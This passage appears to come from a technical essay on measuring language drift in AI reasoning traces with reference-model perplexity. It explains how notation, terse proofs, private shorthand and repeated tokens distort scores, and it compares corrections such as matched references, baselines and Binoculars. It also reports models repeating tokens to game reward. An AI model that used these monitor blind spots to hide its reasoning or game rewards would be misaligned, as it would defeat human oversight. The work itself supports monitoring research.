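The three terms are the effect of the mix, the change in the prose, and the change in the notation. In the hidden-drift example, the mix contributes 0.4 × (1 − 2.5) = −0.6 bits and the prose contributes 0.4 × (4 − 2.5) = +0.6 bits, so they cancel.

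Prose and notation can both become harder to predict while the perplexity of the whole trace falls. If the prose rises from 2.5 to 3 bits per token and the notation from 1 to 1.2, but notation grows from 20 to 60 percent of the tokens, overall perplexity falls from 4.6 to 3.8.

The factor 1 − *f*₂ also makes drift harder to detect in traces with more notation. If the prose worsens by one bit per token, perplexity rises by 74 percent in a trace that is 20 percent notation, but by only 32 percent in one that is 60 percent notation.

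These effects matter most when the mix of prose and notation changes systematically. Algebra problems produce more notation than history questions, so average scores will differ between the subjects even if the model writes equally clearly about both. During training, a model may gradually replace sentences with equations, which would make its perplexity rise or fall steadily, much as a change in its language would. Such a shift might also explain part of the fall in perplexity reported in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*.

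### A terse proof

In the earlier invented example, the five-line proof that the square of an even number is even had 40 tokens and 54 bits of surprisal, for a perplexity of 2.5. A mathematician might just write "*n* = 2*k*, so *n*² = 2(2*k*²)," which has 16 tokens. If they carry 35 bits in total, the perplexity is 4.6. The short proof has less total surprisal, but its perplexity is higher because it leaves out the predictable words that lowered the long proof's average.

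Whether the short proof counts as drift depends on whose writing it is compared with. Mathematicians often write this way, but school pupils rarely do, and Sullivan and Koller's definition doesn't specify which group the human distribution should describe.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes it easier to describe the problem with traces that are too short, because it grades legibility and coverage separately, each from 0 to 4. A trace is legible if a person with the user's language abilities can follow it, even if the reasoning is wrong. It has good coverage if a person with the user's expertise can reach the same answer without working out any difficult steps alone. An overly terse proof can be perfectly legible and still have poor coverage. Its perplexity may rise, but that doesn't mean the language has drifted.

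### Consistent shorthand

A model might invent a code word for a step it often takes and use it consistently. Suppose the word has 12 bits of surprisal the first time and half a bit each later time, because the reference model can copy it. Over 20 uses, it averages 1.1 bits, well below the 2.5 bits of the prose in the table above. Using the code word more often may therefore lower the trace's perplexity, even if no reader knows what the word means.

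This is awkward because Sullivan and Koller are most interested in drift where a model invents coherent language and uses it consistently. They set aside cases where a model merely repeats a token to collect reward. Perplexity would be most useful the first few times the invented language appears and least useful once the model uses it habitually.

Private shorthand can also be hard to tell from a field's jargon. Sullivan and Koller illustrate the style of Anthropic's Claude models with the sentence "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." A plainer version is "Only owners can merge." But programmers do say they "land" a change when they merge it, so part of the original sentence is normal for them. A task-dependent definition of drift should allow for that, but a reference model trained on general text may not.

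A commenter on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, williawa, describes training a small Qwen model to forecast events, with a penalty for traces much shorter or longer than 1,000 tokens. One trace about games consoles contains labels such as "E4" and "E14", which look like a private code but refer to numbered principles that the training was meant to teach the model. The prose around these labels is damaged, with sentences such as "Sony often pushes backward while Nintendo more often leans forward."

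A reference model that hadn't read the principles would probably assign higher surprisal to the labels than to that sentence, which is grammatical and uses common words. williawa notes that the model that wrote the labels doesn't cite the principles accurately, but a wrong label doesn't necessarily have higher surprisal than a right one.

### Ordinary words with a different meaning

In one of Sullivan and Koller's problems, John takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100, with a 30 percent discount for new customers. After reinforcement learning, a small Llama model wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100" and subtracted the discount to get a "total cost of the dog" of $70. It then correctly gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. The problem doesn't give a price for the dog. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the model confused the cost of the dog with the cost of the grooming.

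Every word in the trace is common, the sums are correct and the phrases repeat, so the perplexity is probably low. The model may just have been careless, but Sullivan and Koller's other examples, which they describe as anecdotal, include similar slips by the same trained model. In one, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and the trace contains "2 - 25 = 23". The answer is right, but the formula is wrong. The model seems to have put the numbers in the order of the words "2 fewer than Aaron", which changes the meaning of the minus sign. If this is drift, it is in the notation itself.

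Lee and colleagues found a clearer change of meaning. One of their models used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test examples where the human translation had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. The second model had learned to translate "punk" into the German for "child", so the game still worked.

They also tried to prevent drift by rewarding English that an outside language model found probable. This helped, but it made surprisal a poor guide to the remaining drift, because the models had been trained to lower it. Models trained with only this reward produced slightly less surprising English than models that also had to match their English to pictures, but their English was further from the human translations, whichever of four language models supplied the reward. These models had also learned to overuse quotation marks, which are common in the text that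 language models learn from.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift affects grammar and fluency, semantic drift affects whether words fit what they describe, and pragmatic drift is a gap between what a message means to its intended recipient and what it means to a person. The paper uses probability under a general language model to measure only structural drift.

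Their test of pragmatic drift is especially relevant because people had written all the captions used as messages. A speaker model chose a caption for one of two pictures, and a listener had to pick the right picture. When reinforcement learning adjusted only how the speaker chose captions, human listeners succeeded 92 percent of the time and the listener model 88 percent. When training also adjusted how both models processed the pictures, the listener model reached 96 percent and human listeners fell to 88.

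In one case, the speaker model chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener model still picked the right one. The two models had apparently learned to associate the sentence with something outside its ordinary meaning. A perplexity score could not reveal this, because a human wrote the sentence. The experiment used short captions, not reasoning traces, but a sentence or formula in a trace could acquire an extra meaning in the same way.

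### Code fragments and repeated symbols

Drift can also consist of notation. The traces in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a paper from the SPAR research programme, contain junk strings such as "DataURL", "MethodInfo" and "borderTop". These could be names from computer programs, but they are irrelevant to a problem about saving up for a phone.

A high perplexity score would probably be a justified warning here. If a reference model assigns a token the same probability as every other token in a vocabulary of 150,000, its surprisal is about 17 bits. Adding 60 such tokens to 150 sound ones of 2 bits each would raise the perplexity from 4 to about 78. A user who has learned to blame high scores on code might dismiss this one as well.

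In a subtler case, a trace about walnut trees adds the existing trees to the new ones near the end but labels the total as cents, writing "cents = 4 + 6 = 10". The sum is correct and the line looks like ordinary code. Only the word "cents" is likely to be surprising, and the predictable symbols after it reduce its effect on the perplexity score.

In other runs, the training rewarded the model for moving away from its original probabilities. One model solved a problem about after-work activities, then repeated "!$" for hundreds of tokens. Suppose the useful part of such a trace has 300 tokens at 3 bits each, for a perplexity of 8. The tail has 600 tokens, the first ten at 10 bits each and the rest at 0.1 bits each, because the reference can by then predict the pattern. The whole trace then has a perplexity of only 2.3.

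The project didn't publish perplexity scores for these traces, but other researchers have met the same problem. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) reports both the perplexity of generated texts and how varied their tokens are, because repetitive text can have low perplexity. Measuring variety would catch a tail of two alternating symbols, but not Franca and Tong's list of 400 common tokens, which is more varied by this measure than real web text.

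Repetition doesn't always lower surprisal. One of Lazaridou and colleagues' models wrote messages like "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated many times. Its messages had an average log probability of −442 under the researchers' language model, compared with about −9 for ordinary captions. Larger modern reference models are probably much better at predicting repetition, but the score would still depend on how early the model began to predict the pattern.

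Another model in the SPAR project worked out that Bob would have 26 marbles, then repeated `\boxed{26}` dozens of times. Each copy is correct LaTeX for marking a final answer, and the answer is right, but a person would have written it once.

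## Matching the reference model or correcting its baseline

An evaluator can try to remove the effect of notation while still scoring every token, either by choosing a reference model trained on the notation or by subtracting the surprisal that is normal for such text. Published experiments show that a matched reference model gives mathematics lower perplexity, but only if its training data resembles the particular kind of mathematics in the trace. Both methods also need text that is known to be sound, and little such text resembles exploratory reasoning.

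### Further training on mathematics

Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *ProofNet*, trained two mathematical models called ProofGPT. They started from Pythia, a family of open general-purpose models, and continued its training on the proof-pile, a collection of mathematical text. They then measured perplexity on unseen parts of the same collection:

| Model | ArXiv mathematics papers | Whole proof-pile |
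|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 3.82 | 4.12 |
| ProofGPT 1.3B | 3.17 | 3.47 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.36 | 3.62 |
| ProofGPT 6.7B | 3.12 | 3.43 |

The extra training lowered perplexity on the papers by 17 percent for the smaller model and 7 percent for the larger one. The small ProofGPT model did better than a general model with five times as many parameters, so a small matched reference may substitute well for a large general one.

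The improvement would probably be greater for a reference model trained on less mathematics. Pythia had already been trained on the Pile's research papers and code. Gao and colleagues' CC-100 model predicted research papers less well than web prose, so it has much more room to improve.

The test also suited ProofGPT. Research papers supply about 93 percent of the proof-pile's tokens, and the test papers came from the same source. Formal proofs supply only about 1 percent, so even the score for the whole collection barely reflects how well the models predict Lean. When Azerbayev and colleagues asked the ProofGPT models to translate theorem statements into Lean, neither model got any right. They suggest the models were too small, and writing Lean is also harder than scoring it. Still, low perplexity on a mathematical collection doesn't show that a model has learned every notation in it.

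### Which mathematics the reference has read

Some general-purpose models may have trained on few formulas even if their training data included many pages about mathematics. Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenWebMath* that the usual tools for extracting text from web pages often lose or damage LaTeX. They built a dataset of 14.7 billion tokens from mathematical web pages and preserved the formulas. Most of it comes from forums where people discuss how to solve problems.

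To test the collection, they trained models of the same design, with 1.4 billion parameters, on equal amounts of different text. They scored the models on the school word problems in GSM8K and on MATH, which contains competition problems in seven subjects. Three of the subjects appear here:

| Training text | GSM8K | MATH, prealgebra | MATH, intermediate algebra | MATH, geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
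| The Pile | 2.203 | 1.913 | 1.842 | 1.950 |
| ProofPile | 2.235 | 1.737 | 1.574 | 1.723 |
| OpenWebMath | 1.908 | 1.629 | 1.595 | 1.575 |
| Half ProofPile, half OpenWebMath | 1.897 | 1.606 | 1.530 | 1.560 |

The model trained on OpenWebMath beat the one trained on the Pile on GSM8K and on every subject in MATH. The model trained on ProofPile (the same proof-pile that ProofGPT used) also beat the Pile model on every MATH subject, but did slightly worse on GSM8K (2.235 against 2.203). This is probably because research papers contain plenty of algebra but few stories about everyday situations like shopping. ProofPile also includes text from the MATH dataset, which may have helped on MATH. A reference model should therefore be matched to a narrower category than "mathematics", since one that predicts research papers well could still give a trace about school arithmetic a high perplexity.

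Paster and colleagues call these figures perplexities, but they look more like average losses in natural-log units. Their table gives 1.943 on GSM8K for Pythia 1.4B, which had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. That is 0.96 bits per token if it is a perplexity and 2.8 bits if it is a loss. The second is much closer to the 2.7 bits that Papamichalis and Ruane found for the same model's average entropy on GSM8K solutions. If the figures are losses, the perplexities on GSM8K would be about 9.1 for the Pile model, 9.3 for ProofPile and 6.7 for OpenWebMath, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

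The half-and-half model had the best score on every test, although it saw only half as much of each collection. Training on a wider range of mathematics seems to help, and beyond that the exact proportions may not matter much. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, trained larger mathematical models on a mixture of papers, mathematical web pages and code. They first compared six mixtures in short training runs and chose the one with the lowest perplexity on MATH, though the scores ranged only from 1.478 to 1.489.

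An evaluator could choose a reference model in the same way, by using several candidates to score a sample of sound text that resembles the traces. The candidates shouldn't have read the sample, because memorised text gets too low a perplexity. Azerbayev and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the MATH test problems and 0.6 percent of the solutions shared a run of 30 tokens with a document in Llemma's training data. On GSM8K, they found two such problems and no solutions, so copying is unlikely to explain OpenWebMath's advantage there.

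Matching the reference model is hardest for formal proofs because so little text of that kind exists. Azerbayev and colleagues note that one large code collection contains over 700 gigabytes of Python but only 322 megabytes of Lean.

### A perplexity filter for mathematical text

Paster and colleagues also used a domain-matched reference model to clean their own collection. After removing pages that weren't in English or weren't about mathematics, they scored the rest with an n-gram model trained on ProofPile and discarded every page with a perplexity above 15,000.

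This is close to the proposed check on reasoning traces, since both use a matched reference and apply a fixed threshold to text full of formulas. It also avoids the apparent mistake of the CC-100 filter, which scored all web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia.

This threshold is very lenient, however. A perplexity of 15,000 is 13.9 bits per token. Suppose a sound page has a perplexity of 1,000 under the n-gram model, or about 10 bits per token, and nonsense tokens have 20 bits each. Nonsense would have to make up nearly 40 percent of the tokens before the filter removed the page. That is reasonable when the aim is to keep as much useful text as possible, as it was for Paster and colleagues. A monitor meant to detect a few strange phrases in a readable trace would need a much lower threshold, which would risk more false alarms.

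### Giving the reference the problem and sample solutions

A cheaper way to match a reference is to put relevant text in its context. If *c* contains the problem and perhaps some sample solutions, the average surprisal of a trace *z* with *N* tokens is

$$\bar{s}(z \mid c) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 R(z_t \mid c, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

The reference model *R* reads *c*, but only the trace's tokens enter the average, as in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) instead averaged over both the question and the worked reasoning, which suited its purpose of finding out how unusual its tasks were. If that average were used to judge a trace, an unusual question could raise the score.

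When the context includes the problem, many symbols that would otherwise be new in the trace are copies from the problem. In the earlier five-line proof about even numbers, the version with *q* and *h* had 64 bits of surprisal over 40 tokens, including 8 bits for the first *q*. If the problem had already used *q* for the number, that token might have only half a bit of surprisal. The perplexity would then fall from 3.0 to 2.7 with no change to the trace.

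Sample solutions can show the reference model how people lay out an argument and which names they use. No one seems to have measured how much they lower the perplexity of reasoning traces, but experiments with Lean suggest they could help. In *ProofNet*, Azerbayev and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex model four related statements from Lean's Mathlib library before it translated a theorem. The share of its translations that were valid Lean rose from 23.7 to 45.2 percent, while the share that were correct rose only from 13.4 to 16.1 percent. In one case, Codex had invented the name `simple_group`, and one of the four statements contained the real name, `is_simple_group`. A reference model should likewise assign a much higher probability to an exact library name after a sample that contains it.

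Context may not replace training, though. Azerbayev and colleagues prompted both Llemma and Code Llama, the model it was built from, with three examples of Lean proof steps. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llemma proved 26.2 percent of the test theorems, and Code Llama at the same size proved 20.5 percent. The prompts also included Lean's description of what remained to be proved. An evaluator could insert the same descriptions before each step of a formal proof, so that the reference model wouldn't have to infer the goal, and leave them out of the average.

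The samples have to come from people or from checked traces. If they come from the model under test, the reference will pick up that model's private shorthand along with its notation. They also shouldn't include a solution to the same problem, because the reference could then predict the trace's calculations by copying from it. Extra context tends to lower the scores of sound traces too, so the evaluator has to reset the threshold whenever the samples change.

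### Subtracting one model's score from another's

The second repair keeps a general-purpose reference and corrects its score. The relative measure that Gao and colleagues used to judge GPT-3 on the Pile is one such correction. They would have liked to train a second GPT-3 on the Pile for comparison, but couldn't afford to, so they used their small model trained on the Pile instead. For each component, they calculated

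$$\Delta_{\text{set}} = \left(L^{\text{GPT3}}_{\text{set}} - L^{\text{GPT3}}_{\text{owt2}}\right) - \left(L^{\text{Pile}}_{\text{set}} - L^{\text{Pile}}_{\text{owt2}}\right)$$

Here *L* is a model's loss, and "owt2" is OpenWebText2, which closely resembles GPT-3's training data. The first bracket is how much higher GPT-3's loss is on the component than on web prose. The second is the same gap for a model trained on both, which serves as an estimate of the real difference in difficulty.

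On arXiv papers, for example, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.770 bits per byte, against 0.624 on web prose, a gap of 0.146. The Pile model scored 0.795 on arXiv and 0.994 on web prose, a gap of −0.199. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives a corrected difference of 0.345. The same calculation gives about 0.37 for GitHub, 0.87 for DM Mathematics and 0.00 for Books3, a collection of books. Gao and colleagues treat results like the one for Books3 as a sanity check, because GPT-3 had trained on similar text. They caution that the measure is only a proxy, since a larger model may improve more on some kinds of text than on others.

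In a check on traces, this formula would measure how unfamiliar the notation is to the reference model, rather than drift. A Lean proof would have a high value if its surprisal were high under the general reference and low under the matched model. Nonsense would have high surprisal under both models, so most of it would cancel. The formula could still help explain an alarm. If a trace's high score largely disappears under a matched model, the notation was probably responsible. If the score is high under both models, the cause is something else, such as drift or many new numbers.

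An older method, now widely known as Moore–Lewis selection, makes a similar comparison for single sentences. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, wanted to find sentences in a large general collection *N* that resembled a small specialised collection *I*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sentence *s* belongs with the specialised text is proportional to

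$$\frac{P(s \mid I)}{P(s \mid N)}$$

They estimated the two probabilities with a language model trained on each collection. Taking logarithms and dividing by the length of the sentence gives the score

$$H_I(s) - H_N(s)$$

where *H* is the average surprisal per word under each model. A low score means that the specialised model predicts the sentence better than the general model does. Moore and Lewis gave the two models similar amounts of training text and the same vocabulary, so that neither difference would distort the comparison.

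Dividing the difference in log probability by length was essential. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the undivided difference had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, compared with 0.04 for the difference per word. Selecting by the undivided difference was not significantly better than selecting at random. Reasoning traces vary in length far more than sentences do, so any correction for them should also use averages per token.

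Moore and Lewis tested the method with speeches from the European Parliament as the specialised text. A model trained on the whole general collection had a perplexity of 135 on new speeches. Training only on sentences with low perplexity under the specialised model reduced this to 124. Selecting sentences by the difference instead reduced it to 101, with less than 7 percent of the collection. The subtraction helped because a sentence can score low under the specialised model just because it is easy to predict.

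The choice of the two models matters a great deal for detecting drift. Suppose one was trained on mathematics and the other on general text. A derivation might have 2 bits per token under the first and 3.5 under the second, a difference of −1.5. Ordinary prose might have 3 bits under both and nonsense 15 under both, so the difference would identify mathematics but wouldn't distinguish prose from nonsense, since both would score zero.

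A more useful pair would be a model of human mathematical writing and the model that generated the trace. If the model of human writing were accurate, the difference in their surprisals would on average equal the generating model's divergence from human writing, which is the drift term in the earlier decomposition. But this requires the generating model's probabilities, which outsiders often can't get, and an accurate model of human reasoning, which was missing in the first place.

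The abstract of *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017), printed in Ohio State University's seminar notice *Clippers 10/13*, praises the Moore–Lewis method but identifies a structural problem in how it treats the two collections as opposite ends of one spectrum. If both come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero and the method produces no ranking. Newer general-purpose models were probably trained on so much mathematics that comparing them with a mathematical model could become uninformative in the same way.

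### Subtracting the average for sound text

Another form of baseline correction needs only one model. The evaluator scores a sample of sound text of the same kind as the trace and subtracts the sample's average. If the proportions of prose and notation vary from trace to trace, the baseline should vary with them:

$$C(z) = \bar{s}_R(z) - \left[(1-f)\,b_P + f\,b_F\right]$$

Here *f* is the share of notation in the trace, and $b_P$ and $b_F$ are the average surprisals of sound prose and sound notation under the reference *R*. A value near zero means that the trace is about as surprising as sound text with the same mix of prose and notation.

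Correcting the baseline would reveal the hidden drift in the previous section's invented example. In that example, a sound trace with 20 percent notation and a trace with 60 percent notation and worse prose both averaged 2.2 bits per token. The baseline is 2.2 bits for the first trace and 1.6 for the second, so the corrected scores are 0 and 0.6.

The correction assumes that the notation in the trace is similar to that in the sample, so it would still penalise a trace with an unusual number of trial values.

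### Dividing by the expected surprisal

A model's own predictions can provide a baseline for each token, which helps with new numbers. The best-known method of this kind is Binoculars, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, designed to detect machine-written text. It uses two closely related models with the same tokenizer. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) gives the formula that the official code uses, which is equivalent, apart from a minus sign, to

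$$B(z) = \frac{\sum_t -\log_2 q(w_t)}{\sum_t \sum_v -p(v)\,\log_2 q(v)}$$

where *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities at position *t*, given the text so far. The numerator is the surprisal of the actual tokens under *q*. The denominator is the surprisal that *q* would have on average if *p* had chosen each token.

Hans and colleagues introduced the denominator to deal with the "capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the request as context, the answer contains many surprising words, so raw perplexity makes it look human. Their reference model gave it an average surprisal of 2.20, well above the usual level for both human and machine text. But its Binoculars score was only 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901 for human writing, so the method correctly classified it as machine-written. If the 2.20 is the numerator, the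 expected surprisal at those points in the text was about 3.0, so the text was less surprising than expected.

New numbers in a trace should behave similarly. If both models assign equal probability to every three-digit number, the expected surprisal of the next one is about 10 bits, and so is the actual surprisal of whichever number appears. An odd word in the middle of a familiar phrase has a higher surprisal than expected, because the expected surprisal is low where the next word is easy to predict.

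The invented traces below each have 100 tokens and an average surprisal of 3.6 bits, which gives a perplexity of 12. In the arithmetic trace, 80 words have a surprisal of 2 bits each and 20 new numbers have 10 bits each, all matching the expected surprisal under the models' predictions. In the drifted trace, 90 words have 2 bits each and ten wrong words have 18 bits each, where the expected surprisal was 2 bits. The third trace is a sound Lean proof in a notation for which the models' predictions are overconfident. The "normal" column gives the average for a sample of sound traces of the same kind.

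| Trace | Actual bits | Expected bits | Normal bits | Actual ÷ expected | Actual − normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with many new numbers | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Prose with ten wrong words | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Lean proof | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Both corrections rank the drifted trace clearly highest, whereas raw perplexity couldn't separate the three traces. Expected surprisal accounts for the new numbers in the arithmetic, but the Lean proof still looks somewhat suspicious because the models' predictions were overconfident. The sample baseline accounts for the Lean proof but leaves the arithmetic looking slightly suspicious, since this trace has more new numbers than most. An evaluator could combine the corrections by comparing a trace's ratio with the usual ratio for sound traces of its kind.

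Real drift may raise the ratio less than in this example. When Hans and colleagues scored random sequences of tokens, the ratio averaged only about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human text. After a stretch of nonsense, the models' predictions presumably spread over many tokens, so their expected surprisal rises too. A few wrong words in a clear passage could therefore have a higher ratio than a long stretch of gibberish.

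The ratio is also unstable for very predictable notation. If a passage of code has an expected surprisal of 0.5 bits per token and an actual surprisal of 0.8, the ratio is 1.6, though the difference is only 0.3 bits. For traces that are mostly code or formulas, subtracting the expected surprisal is probably safer than dividing by it.

Hans and colleagues did not test source code. Their thresholds separate human from machine writing, so they can't be applied to traces, which are all written by a model, whether readable or not. Their detector confidently classified the random sequences as human, because a language model would be unlikely to write them. *SPADE* (2026) runs the method with newer pairs from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families as well as the original Falcon pair. The newer models should predict notation better than Falcon does, but that alone doesn't establish what ratio a sound trace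 should have.

### Finding text that is known to be sound

Other reasoning traces are the obvious text for training a matched reference model. The model would learn their notation, false starts and habit of checking each step, but it would also learn any drift they contain. A code word might have 12 bits of surprisal under a general reference but only 1 bit under a reference trained on thousands of traces that use it. The score would then no longer flag the word, even though readers still wouldn't know what it means. Nothing in the training would teach the reference to distinguish legitimate abbreviations from private ones.

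Training the reference on a different model's traces would reduce this risk. Sullivan and Koller report that separate reinforcement-learning runs drift in distinct ways, even when they start from the same model and use the same data. A reference trained on one run's traces might therefore assign high perplexity to another run's inventions. But if both models picked up the same odd habits before the runs began, or from a shared teacher, the reference would assign those habits low perplexity.

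Older reference models have an advantage. Apart from some Lean data, Llemma's mathematical training text dates from April 2023 or earlier, before reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 existed. Newer general-purpose models may have been trained on many machine-written traces from the web, which would lower their surprisal on both notation and drift.

Human text avoids this problem, but most mathematical writing presents finished solutions and rarely records the attempts that failed. A reference model trained only on polished proofs might predict every formula in a trace and still assign high surprisal to "Wait, that can't be right, try 685." Matching the notation can therefore leave the prose mismatched. Forum discussions are probably the closest large source, and about 18 percent of the pages in OpenWebMath come from Stack Exchange sites. But people there are usually explaining something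 to another person rather than working it out for themselves.

Correcting the baseline takes less text than training a reference model because it only requires estimating a few averages. Someone still has to check that the sample is sound, ideally by reading it. If a tenth of the sample has drifted by 1.6 bits per token, the baseline rises by 0.16 bits and hides that much drift in every trace. Traces from an early stage of training are a convenient substitute for a checked sample, but they only show how far the writing has changed since then. That change could be drift, or the model may have learned to solve harder problems that need more notation.

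The sample also has to be large enough to test the false-alarm rate the evaluator wants. Hans and colleagues set their threshold so that the detector would misclassify one human text in 10,000. To test a similar threshold for drift, an evaluator would need at least 10,000 sound traces of each kind that has its own threshold to expect even one false alarm per kind. Dividing traces into narrower kinds makes each baseline fit better but leaves fewer examples for estimating it.

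## Masking notation and scoring only the prose

An evaluator can leave notation out of the average and score only the prose, instead of correcting for the surprisal of notation. If the formulas stay in the reference model's context, a change in the mix of prose and notation no longer shifts the score. But a prose-only score uses fewer tokens and can't reveal a problem in the notation. It also depends on rules for telling notation from prose, and those rules often fail. Reporting separate scores for prose, numerals and other notation is usually better.

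### Four procedures on one trace

Suppose a problem asks whether a square flower bed fits in a garden, and a model writes:

"The sides add up to 4*s* = 28. So *s* = 7 and the area is 49. That is too big for the garden."

If every word, number, symbol and full stop is one token, the trace has 20 prose tokens and eight notation tokens. An evaluator can score the prose in four ways:

1. Keep the notation in the context, but average only the prose tokens.
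2. Replace each notation span with a placeholder: "The sides add up to MATH. So MATH and the area is MATH. That is too big for the garden."
3. Delete the notation: "The sides add up to. So and the area is. That is too big for the garden."
4. Extract the sentences that contain no notation and score them alone: "That is too big for the garden."

All four calculate the same kind of average:

$$\bar{s}_P = -\frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{t \in P}\log_2 R\big(w_t \mid g(w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\big)$$

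Here *P* is the set of prose tokens that the procedure scores, $n_P$ is the number of tokens in *P*, and *g* is whatever the procedure does to the earlier text. Only the first procedure leaves that text unchanged.

The table gives invented surprisals in bits. In the first three columns, the reference model has also read the problem.

| Token | Notation kept | Placeholders | Notation deleted | Sentence extracted |
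|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop after "to" | 1 | 2 | 7 | – |
| "and" | 3 | 4 | 9 | – |
| "area" | 3 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Full stop after "is" | 1 | 1 | 8 | – |
| "That" | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| "too" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| "big" | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "garden" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| All other prose tokens | 25 | 25 | 25 | 6 |
| Total bits | 45 | 49 | 67 | 26 |
| Prose tokens scored | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Perplexity | 4.8 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 9.5 |

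When the notation stays in the context but is left out of the average, each word keeps the surprisal it had in the full trace. The result is the prose perplexity from the earlier formula for mixed texts, which would have revealed the drift in the previous invented example. Wang, Miao and colleagues similarly left the first token of each reasoning step out of their averages.

Masked notation still has some effect on the prose score. The surprisal of the first word after a formula includes the surprisal of the formula ending there, just as the surprisal of a formula's opening symbol includes that of a formula starting. An evaluator has to decide whether to count these tokens as prose or notation. Unfamiliar notation may also make the next sentence harder to predict, for example if the reference model assigns high probability to more Lean after a block of Lean.

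A placeholder shows the reference model where something is missing but not what it was. The formula in "So *s* = 7 and" acts as a whole clause, while the number in "the area is 49" acts as a noun. Using the same placeholder for both hides this difference and makes "and" harder to predict. Improta and colleagues used different placeholders for different roles in code, which might help here too. The average should exclude the placeholders themselves, because the first one could easily have a surprisal of more than ten bits.

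Deletion leaves broken sentences. In the example it adds 22 bits, 19 of them on the three tokens immediately after a gap. A trace with more formulas has more gaps, so the score again depends on the amount of notation, which deletion was supposed to prevent. The effect may be smaller in practice, since Paster and colleagues found that common tools for extracting web text often lose LaTeX, so many reference models were probably trained on sentences with missing formulas. An evaluator could also train a reference model on text with the notation deleted, as Rahman did with code.

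Extraction keeps the sentences grammatical but removes their context. The last sentence averaged 2.25 bits per token in the full trace and 3.25 when scored alone, so lost context caused the whole rise. Extraction also discards 12 of the 20 prose tokens. In a mathematical trace, the sentences without notation are likely to be remarks such as "Wait, let me check that", while the sentences that make the argument usually contain a formula.

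The first procedure is the best default for measurement because it changes the least. But all the figures above are invented, and the size of the differences on real traces would depend on the reference model.

### Telling notation from prose

The simplest rules match delimiters. LaTeX formulas usually stand between dollar signs or between `\(` and `\)`, and code blocks usually begin and end with three backticks. These rules work well when a trace uses the delimiters consistently, but dollar signs also mark prices, which are common in school word problems. In `The phone costs $300 and he has saved $120`, a rule that removes everything between two dollar signs would treat "300 and he has saved" as a formula.

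A missing delimiter can cause more serious errors. If a formula has no closing delimiter, the rule may treat the prose after it as notation and the next formula as prose. Drifted traces probably contain more of these errors than sound ones, so the rules may fail most often on the traces where the evaluator most needs them.

Delimiters also miss algebra that the writer didn't mark, as in "so x is 3". Rules based on character classes can catch it by treating digits, operators, Greek letters and single letters as notation. Here they would mask "x" and "3". But the same rules would also mask the English words "a" and "I". In "let a be a prime", they would mask both the variable "a" and the article "a".

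Variables with ordinary names cause the opposite error. In `total = price * count`, character rules match only the two symbols, so the three names count as prose. A delimiter rule, however, masks prose inside a formula, such as the text in a LaTeX `\text{...}` command.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) counts switches between Chinese and English in reasoning traces. It doesn't count a formula in Latin letters as a switch to English, because Chinese writers use the same formulas. The program removes text between LaTeX delimiters, then digits, brackets, operators and Greek letters, and searches what remains for runs of Chinese characters and runs of English letters.

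To handle the remaining notation, the program ignores function names such as "sin", "cos" and "ln", common variable names such as "ab", geometric labels such as "ABCD", single letters, and sequences of two or three capitals. The last two rules also discard the word "a" and abbreviations such as "LCM" (least common multiple). This hardly affects the count of language switches, because the neighbouring words still show the language, but it matters more for perplexity, where every discarded token changes the average.

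Missed notation can also affect the count of language switches. If the program misses "sin" in a Chinese sentence, it records one switch into English and another back. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 7.2 switches per problem when Li and colleagues prompted it in Chinese, so four missed function names would add eight switches and more than double the count. In an English trace, they would add none. Such errors could therefore exaggerate the difference between Chinese prompts, where 77.4 percent of responses contained a switch, and English prompts, where 0.6 percent did. But the paper's examples include complete English sentences inside Chinese traces, so missed notation can't explain the whole difference.

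One experiment forced the model to write in a single language, which required a rule for identifying mathematics while the model was still writing. The program entered a "math mode" at any opening bracket and left it at the matching closing bracket, so it also counted ordinary remarks in parentheses as mathematics.

A tagger, a model trained to label each token as prose or notation, could use the surrounding words to recognise that "x" is a variable in "so x is 3". Someone would first have to label example traces by hand, and some labels, such as the one for "3" in "3 apples", are a matter of judgement. A tagger trained only on coherent traces might also label gibberish as notation, because gibberish doesn't look like the prose in its training data.

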